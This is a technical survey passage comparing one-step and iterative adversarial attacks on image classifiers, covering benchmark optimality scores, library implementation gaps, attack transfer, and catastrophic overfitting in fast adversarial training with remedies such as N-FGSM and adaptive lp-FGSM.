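Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget l2 attack succeeds. They start at ε = 1, doubling ε after each failure and halving it after each success until they have one budget that works and one that doesn't, then narrow the range by binary search. Every attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation found, even if the attack later moves on to a worse one.

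This search can slightly understate the strength of a one-step attack. As a perturbation grows along one fixed direction, the image may cross into a wrong class at a length of 0.3 and return to the correct class at 0.8. If the search tries a length of 1 first and then only longer perturbations, it misses the first crossing.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first build a reference from all the attacks they tested, taking the shortest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image. They then plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve up to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the reference fools the network on every image. The attack's optimality is

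$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where ρ is clean accuracy, A is the attack's area and A* is the reference's area. An attack that matches the reference scores 100%. Suppose there are two images, with reference distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and an attack that needs 0.3 and 0.5. Then ε₀ is 0.4, the areas are 0.35 and 0.30, and the attack scores 0.05/0.10 = 50%.

The reference is only the best known result, so an attack can score 100% and still be far from the worst case if all the attacks miss a short perturbation.

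### What the benchmark found

Across five CIFAR-10 networks, the one-step l2 attack scored 37.9% on average, among the lowest of the attacks tested, while DDN scored 92.9%. The table gives the optimality (%) of the attacks on three of these networks. Each row uses a single library's implementation. The last column gives the number of gradients per image on the adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | k-winners-take-all | Gradients |
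|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step l2 | 45.5 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 20 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 56 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 | 799 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.2 | 1,619 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 915 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 | 1,000 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 | 999 |

The one-step attack used 20 gradients only because the benchmark reran it for every budget, although one would have been enough.

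If the reference distances are spread evenly between 0 and ε₀, an attack that always needs a perturbation r times as long has an optimality of 1/r. On this assumption, one-step perturbations are about 2.2 times as long as necessary on the undefended network, where optimality is 45.5%, and 2.8 times as long on the adversarially trained one. If most images have distances well below ε₀, as seems likely, the same scores imply larger factors. An optimality of 45.5% doesn't mean that one step fools 45.5% as many images.

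On the adversarially trained network, the one-step attack failed on nearly 8% of images at every length searched. DDN eventually succeeded on all of them.

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output can therefore jump when the input changes slightly, and its gradient is a poor guide to the location of the class boundary. DeepFool fooled this network on every image, but its perturbations were so long that its optimality was below 1%. FAB did almost as badly. Both attacks estimate the distance to the boundary from the gradient, whereas the one-step attack finds its step length with a separate search. This difference probably explains why the one-step attack did better.

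The one-step approach did better under an l∞ limit than under an l2 limit. The sign attack averaged 62.9% on the same five networks, against 97.6% for the best iterative attack, so a result for one norm doesn't reliably predict the result for the other.

### The same attack in different libraries

Some gaps between implementations of the same attack are as large as the gap between one-step and many-step attacks. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the original FMN code scored 97.6% and a library version scored 66.2%. On ImageNet, two versions of Auto-PGD with an l2 budget scored 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the weaker version used the cross-entropy loss, while the stronger version used the ratio of score differences.

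One library's PGD had a success rate of only 29.4% on the adversarially trained network, below the one-step attack's 35.9%. Another library's Auto-PGD ran a single forward pass on the undefended network, computed no gradients, and reported success on 5.2% of images, probably the ones the network already misclassified. A paper may therefore name the attack and the number of steps but still omit the details that determined the result.

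Nearly all the best attacks in the benchmark divide the gradient by its length or otherwise separate it from the step size. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

### Earlier and later head-to-head results

Most direct comparisons of l2 attacks leave out the one-step attack, so they show how far iterative attacks have improved on one another. The 2018 results of Rony and colleagues are mainly of historical interest. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images:

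| Attack | Gradients per image | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 25 | 0.150 |
| Carlini–Wagner, limited to 100 steps | 91 | 0.162 |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 36,009 | 0.145 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.133 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.132 |

DDN found shorter perturbations than the full Carlini–Wagner search while computing less than 1% as many gradients, and running DDN for ten times as many steps barely improved its results. On an ImageNet network, the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours for 1,000 images, while DDN took less than 10 minutes.

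By 2021 the best minimum-norm attacks reached similar median distances. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, with the same settings for every image, these were 0.66 for DDN, 0.67 for FMN, 0.77 for FAB and 0.86 for Carlini–Wagner. Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks at ε = 0.15, allowing 1,000 queries each. FMN fooled ResNet18 on 65.8% of images and VGG16 on 66.2%, compared with 61.7% and 61.4% for PGD.

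Twenty-step PGD can also miss many adversarial examples. In 2022, Tran and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ImageNet networks with an l2 budget of 0.25. PGD lowered the accuracy of one from 69.96% to 67.98%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 65.00%. On all three networks, PGD caused less than half the drop that AutoAttack did. Both attacks left accuracy high, so the difference would be easy to overlook in a table of robust accuracies.

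Liu and colleagues tested newer attacks in 2026 with an l2 budget of 1.0 and 500 steps. Their own method, SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct class and then raises that of the strongest wrong class by pushing down its competitors. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 trained with a method called MART, SDM succeeded on 68.0% of images, Auto-PGD on 62.1%, PGD on 60.4% and Carlini–Wagner, which they restricted to the same budget, on 48.6%. On the same network with standard adversarial training, all four attacks succeeded on between 70% and 73% of images.

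As printed, SDM's l2 update oddly takes the sign of the normalised gradient and multiplies it by the step size of 0.2. On a CIFAR-10 image, that step has a length of about 11, and projection then shrinks the result to 1. If the code follows the formula, each step discards most of the previous perturbation, so the l2 results may not show the best the method can do.

The most recent evaluations combine attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of forward and backward passes among several minimum-norm attacks and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because further steps rarely help. With a total of 4,000 passes, their l2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. They also found that changing ε from its usual leaderboard value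 moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the l2 ranking.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

In the benchmark, the one-step attack had a lower optimality on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended one. This is surprising because Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to make a network's features change more linearly within the training budget, so one step should come closer to the worst case within that budget.

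Both findings can be right. Optimality covers every budget up to ε₀, which for a robust network may be far larger than the budget used in training. One step could be nearly optimal at ε = 0.5 and still have a low average because it is poor at ε = 2.

DeepFool's results support this explanation, because DeepFool relies on the same linear approximation. Rony and colleagues measured the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of ε = 0.5. The ordinary network kept 38.3% accuracy under DeepFool but only 0.1% under DDN. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues kept 64.7% under DeepFool and 56.9% under DDN, and a network trained on DDN perturbations kept 69.9% and 68.0%. The linear approximation thus overstated accuracy by 38 points on the ordinary network, but by only 8 and 2 points on the others.

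The number of steps an attack needs shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries an attack needed to come within 10% of the median distance it reached after 1,000 queries.

| Network | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, undefended | 12 | 16 |
| Handwritten digits, trained against l∞ attacks | 136 | 94 |
| Handwritten digits, trained for certified l∞ robustness | 474 | 190 |
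| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 13 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 4 | 7 |

A few gradients were almost enough on the CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 attacks, but the digit networks trained for l∞ robustness needed far more gradients than the undefended one. Pintor and colleagues suggest that some robust networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images, which slow the first steps. Knowing that a network is adversarially trained is therefore not enough to predict how well one step will work.

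### How the gap changes with ε

In the curved example, one step achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as ε grows. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found the same trend on a vision transformer that started from adversarially trained weights. As the l∞ budget increased, the perturbations from a one-step sign attack and seven-step PGD differed more in direction, and the one-step attack's loss fell further below PGD's.

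The gap in success rates behaves differently. At a tiny budget no attack works, and at a huge one every reasonable attack does, so the gap is largest somewhere in between. The results of Liu and colleagues show the upper end of this pattern for two 500-step attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Budget ε | PGD success (%) | SDM success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| 1.0 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
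| 1.5 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| 2.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

By ε = 2 the two attacks perform indistinguishably, although they may still produce quite different perturbations. Comparing them at that budget would give almost no evidence about which search is better.

*AEGIS* (2025) tried to stop a face recognition system from recognising three-dimensional avatars of ten people. One-step attacks under l2 and l∞ limits left 80% to 100% of the avatars recognisable. Among iterative attacks, l2 PGD with ε = 6 left 80% recognisable, and DDN, whose perturbations had an average length of about 5.7, left 90%. Each person accounts for ten percentage points, so these results can't show whether iterative attacks work better than one-step attacks.

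Margins are more sensitive than success rates because they also show partial progress. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of pretrained encoders, the typical gain from further steps varied tenfold between encoders, even at a budget as small as ε = 0.25.

### Do one-step perturbations transfer better?

If an attacker has to compute the perturbation on a substitute network, a single step should arguably transfer better than an iterative attack. An iterative attack adjusts its perturbation to details of the substitute's loss surface that another network may not share. However, a single step also depends on the substitute's gradient, so neither attack is likely to transfer well if the two networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular.

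The evidence on whether one-step perturbations transfer between networks is thin and mostly indirect. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that a single l2 step computed on one encoder had little effect on other ordinarily trained encoders, which counts against any general claim that such perturbations transfer well. But Rony and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on their own one-step perturbations remained vulnerable to those from other networks, so one-step perturbations can transfer well enough to defeat a defence.

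Iterative attacks can also transfer between networks. DDN won the untargeted track of a 2018 competition in which attackers had no access to the target's weights, and came third in the targeted track. Rony and colleagues attribute this result to their use of adversarially trained networks as substitutes. Their explanation is consistent with the later finding that adversarially trained encoders share more of their sensitive directions. The choice of substitute may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

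None of these studies ran one-step and iterative l2 attacks at the same ε on the same pairs of networks, so the claim that one step transfers better is still a hypothesis. Testing it would also require several step counts, because an attack could transfer best after a few steps and then transfer less well as it fits the substitute more closely.

### When one step is worth using

The main argument for using one step is that it takes less compute. On a large ImageNet transformer with an l∞ limit, Liu and colleagues report that AutoAttack took about 112 GPU-hours and 100 steps of SDM took 3.12 hours, with almost equal success rates (70.5% and 70.3%). At SDM's speed per step, a one-step attack would take about two minutes.

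A one-step attack is a good first filter. Suppose a programmer has 1,000 images and one step fools the network on 600 of them. Those 600 need no further attack at that budget, because the network has already been fooled on them. Running 1,000 steps on the other 400 brings the total to 401,000 gradients, compared with a million for running 1,000 steps on every image. The saving is smaller on a robust network, which one step fools on few images.

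One step also suits large sweeps over networks, training settings or budgets. Testing 50 networks on 1,000 images each takes 50,000 gradients, compared with 50 million for a 1,000-step attack. But the one-step attack can fall short by different amounts on different networks. In the benchmark, one-step optimality ranged from 25.6% to 45.6% across the five CIFAR-10 networks, so a network could rank highly just because its loss is more curved. Running an iterative attack on a small sample of images from each network would show whether the ranking holds.

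More steps add little or nothing for a model that is nearly linear within the budget, such as a linear classifier or a toy classifier with linear margins. On one benchmark network with a certified defence, the sign attack reached an optimality of 84.1% but the l2 step reached only 45.6%, so near-linearity has to be checked for the norm and budget in question.

Anyone who plans to use an iterative attack should also run the one-step version as a check. An iterative attack that tries the one-step perturbation first and keeps its best result can never do worse than one step. If an iterative attack does worse in practice, the step size, the objective or the code needs checking, as with the PGD implementation that scored 29.4%.

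None of this justifies reporting one-step robust accuracy on its own. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* notes that the sign attack underestimates worst-case vulnerability, and the benchmark shows that the l2 step does too. A correction factor can't fix this, because the size of the error depends on the network, the norm and the budget. The error can be especially large for a network trained to resist one-step attacks, which may withstand a single step and still fail against PGD.

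## What adversarial training with one-step attacks shows

A one-step attack misses some harmful perturbations. A finished network stays fixed under the attack, but in adversarial training each weight update lowers the loss at the perturbed input the attack returned. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the loss surface changes so that the gradient at the clean input no longer points to a harmful perturbation. The one-step loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can reduce it while the worst-case loss stays as high as before.

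### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the sign attack with an l∞ limit of 8/255. The training worked for about 22 epochs, during which the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under the sign attack. Around epoch 23, accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the sign attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone tracking only accuracy under the sign attack would have thought the network had improved.

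Wong and colleagues identified this failure in 2020 and named it catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as a gap between weak and strong attacks, rather than the gap between training and test data seen in ordinary overfitting. The paper also shows that the failure isn't limited to the sign attack. Training on a single iteration of DeepFool collapsed too, around epoch 38 at a limit of 8/255, though not at 6/255.

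Training with a second gradient step helps but does not guarantee robustness. At a perturbation size of 16/255, five networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on two-step PGD had an average robust accuracy of 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Ten-step training reached 33.2%.

### How the loss surface bends

Let t be the distance moved along the attack's direction, and suppose that the loss rises above its clean value by

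$$4h\,\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The slope at the clean input is positive, so the attack steps in this direction. The full step to t = ε does not raise the loss, because the loss has come back down by then, but a step half as long raises it by h. Training evaluates the loss only at t = ε, so it does not penalize an increase in h. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier researchers found a sharp peak of this kind along the sign attack's direction in collapsed networks.

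The gradient's direction also becomes unreliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the l∞ limit around it. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse.

They reproduced the failure in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, nearly all of this filter's ReLUs were inactive, but slight noise activated almost half of them. The gradient at the clean image therefore missed most of the units that matter a short distance away. Setting this one filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

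This explains how a network can defeat the attack, but not why training leads there. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested an explanation by altering the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with one pattern for each class and a strength β that they could vary. For sign-attack training at limits of 4/255 and 6/255, which doesn't collapse on the original images, the outcome depended on β:

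- If β was far below the limit, the network ignored the patterns and trained normally.
- If β was far above it, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- If β was close to the limit, training collapsed.

In the last case, the patterns identify the class perfectly but an attacker can erase them, so a robust network has to combine them with features of the original image. With β = 8/255 and a limit of 6/255, networks trained on PGD did this throughout training, while networks trained on the sign attack did it until about epoch 8 and then lost their accuracy on images without the patterns.

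The curvature of the loss rose steeply under both kinds of training before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD, but under the sign attack it reached about 100 times PGD's final value. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved function, and that the curvature eventually makes the one-step attack fail, after which training stops penalising the easy features. To test this, they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network did not have to combine the two kinds of feature. The curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse in any setting.

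The evidence for unaltered photographs is less direct. Curvature follows the same pattern in these images. Removing high-frequency detail from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0% after sign-attack training at 8/255, but the same filtering didn't help at 16/255.

Curvature can also explain why the attack fails within a single epoch. Roth and colleagues' singular-vector explanation applies at every stage of training, so it can't explain such a sudden change.

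### Adding noise before the step

The first widely used remedy was a random start. The attack adds uniform noise of up to ε to each pixel value, takes a sign step of 1.25ε from there, and clips the total change to the l∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations. Clipping cuts the typical change per value from 8/255 to about 7/255, and curvature affects shorter perturbations less. To test this, they dropped the noise and took a sign step of 7/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full sign step, all with training stopped before any collapse.

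N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It makes two changes:

1. The noise can reach 2ε per value instead of ε.
2. The sign step of length ε starts from the noisy image, and nothing clips the result back to the limit.

If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change per value is √(4/3 + 1) ≈ 1.5 times ε, compared with ε for a plain sign step. Yet N-FGSM avoided collapse at limits where the random start failed. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation and suggest that it smooths the loss surface. They also found that clipping after strong noise removes much of the gradient step, leaving a perturbation closer to pure noise.

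N-FGSM takes about a third as much compute as GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method of penalising differences in gradient direction between nearby points. De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign's robustness. In later tests by Mehouachi and Jabari on a wider CIFAR-10 network, N-FGSM kept 41.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 30.2% at 12/255, where accuracy with the random start had fallen to zero.

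De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that N-FGSM is still prone to collapse at larger perturbation limits. They prevented this by adding a loss computed from interval bounds on each layer's outputs. Those bounds cover every allowed perturbation, so the added loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a misleading gradient can't lower it.

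The perturbation size at which a training method starts to fail is uncertain, because results vary between studies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start networks kept 45.1% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but de Jorge and colleagues report that the method fails at that size. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% with the plain sign attack and 0.1% with a random start. Mehouachi and Jabari, using baseline results from de Jorge and colleagues, list 0.08% for the plain attack and 16.5% for the random start. Near the threshold, the outcome seems to depend on details of the training run.

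### Adapting the norm to the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy needs no noise. They noticed that training collapses when a few input coordinates dominate the gradient, and measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,$$

which equals d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and its sign. A concentrated gradient has a low ratio and therefore points far away from the sign step.

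Their method, adaptive lp-FGSM, replaces the sign step with the lp step and chooses p separately for each image. A setting β says by what fraction to reduce θ, and p follows from

$$\frac{1}{p-1} = \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta} - 1\right).$$

The entropy gap ΔH is the average of log|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus the unweighted average. It estimates how quickly the angle shrinks as p falls.

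For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient entries follow a normal distribution, β = 0.04 gives p ≈ 37. For a more concentrated gradient, with log-normal entries and a cosine of 0.61, p drops to about 22.

Changing p changes the step's direction and, because the method keeps the same ε, also its length. The step's l2 length is about 80% of the sign step's in the normal example and about 68% in the log-normal example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown that shortening steps helps. Comparing the method with a sign step of the same reduced length would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

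On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adaptive lp-FGSM by itself takes 1.02 times as long to train as the plain sign attack and reaches 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. A second version adds a noisy start and penalises differences between the class scores at the starting point and at the attacked image. It reaches 49.62%, but at 1.42 times the training time.

The additions account for much of the higher figure. When Mehouachi and Jabari used them with an ordinary sign step, two of three runs reached 49.34%. The third collapsed at epoch 37, and its best earlier checkpoint scored 39.21%. In this comparison, the adaptive norm mainly made training more stable and raised clean accuracy by about three points. Its simpler version still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 at β = 0.04, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset.

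### Single-step and multi-step training under equal conditions

Those figures come from the test conditions in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which reimplements more than twenty training methods in one codebase. On the two CIFAR datasets, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, with three random seeds and no extra data. The table shows accuracy (%) under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
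|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 43 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 32 |
| Sign attack with random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 32 |
| Plain sign attack | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 33 |

LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information from the perturbations' influence on training, scores within half a point of PGD on all three datasets and takes 33% to 40% of the time. NuAT, which rewards consistent predictions, does as well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on the harder datasets. N-FGSM scores one to three points lower but is faster still. It beats adaptive lp-FGSM without the additions by a point on CIFAR-10, although it did worse than that method on Mehouachi and Jabari's wider network.

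Pan and Yao also list PGD training without weight averaging, at 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Several single-step methods easily beat that figure, but they say they applied weight averaging to every method, so PGD training with weight averaging is the fairer comparison.

The benchmark can hide a collapse because it tests the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, not the final network. This is probably why the plain sign attack scores 37.3%, while the networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained to the end at the same limit had almost no robustness left. The results therefore show what each method can achieve with careful checkpoint selection, not how often it fails.

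### l2 steps and sign steps

Almost all of this evidence concerns l∞ limits. The main result for training on the one-step l2 attack comes from an experiment in the appendix of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' paper. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed at a budget of around ε = 2. At 1.5 it collapsed only when they added class patterns of about the same strength, and at 1 it didn't collapse with any pattern strength they tried. Nobody has published a failure rate over many runs, so we don't know how often l2 training collapses.

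Much of the apparent safety of l2 training comes from its smaller budgets. Sign-attack training on the same architecture works at 6/255 and fails at 8/255, which are l2 lengths of 1.3 and 1.7. Measured in l2 length, this threshold is close to the one for l2 training. But the usual l∞ limit of 8/255 is above the threshold, while the usual l2 budget of 0.5 is only about a quarter of it.

Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison has the same problem. They present l2 training as resistant to collapse because a run stayed stable at ε = 32/255 (0.125), but the sign steps in the run that collapsed were about 14 times as long.

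The basic mechanism should carry over to l2 training, because a one-step l2 attack also evaluates the loss at a single point and curvature causes the same errors. The collapse at ε = 2 confirms that the failure occurs. The experiment with added patterns also suggests that a budget safe on one dataset may not be safe on another.

De Jorge and colleagues, De Palma and colleagues, and the benchmark all worked with l∞ limits, so the remedies are untested for an l2 ball. Doubling the noise may not be right there, and the methods may rank differently. Adaptive lp-FGSM has little to offer here, because an l2 budget already fixes p at 2. The collapse threshold is also unknown for larger images and for encoders trained on feature distance instead of a classification loss.

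### Testing an encoder trained on one-step perturbations

An encoder trained on one-step perturbations needs to be tested with an iterative attack, whatever norm the training used. Its accuracy under the training attack can't show whether it is still robust. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, that accuracy doubled when the robustness disappeared.

Testing with PGD alone may not reveal that a network has collapsed. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD could not find harmful perturbations after the collapse, but AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, could. In the benchmark, a single-step method called SSAT kept 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. Another, ELLE, averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. Two runs near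 47% and one near 3% would produce that average and spread. If those were the results, ten-step PGD did not detect that one of the networks had collapsed.

Two checks that take little compute can give early warning during training that the model is overfitting to the one-step attack. One is to run PGD on a small batch after every epoch and watch for a growing gap between its loss and the one-step loss. The other is to check whether the one-step perturbation does more damage at half its size than at full size.

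The toy autoencoders that Gorton and Lewis, and later Elimadi, trained on one-step perturbations still need a test with an iterative attack, because the claim that they are less vulnerable depends on how strong the test attack is. The finding that they store fewer features comes directly from the weights, so attack strength doesn't affect it.

Nobody has reported catastrophic overfitting in these autoencoders, and the noise added before the step may help prevent it. But small networks can collapse too, as one with four filters did. Training could also defeat the attack by making the output biases more negative, which leaves more ReLUs inactive on clean inputs. The test should therefore include PGD with random starts of several sizes, as well as the analytic attack.
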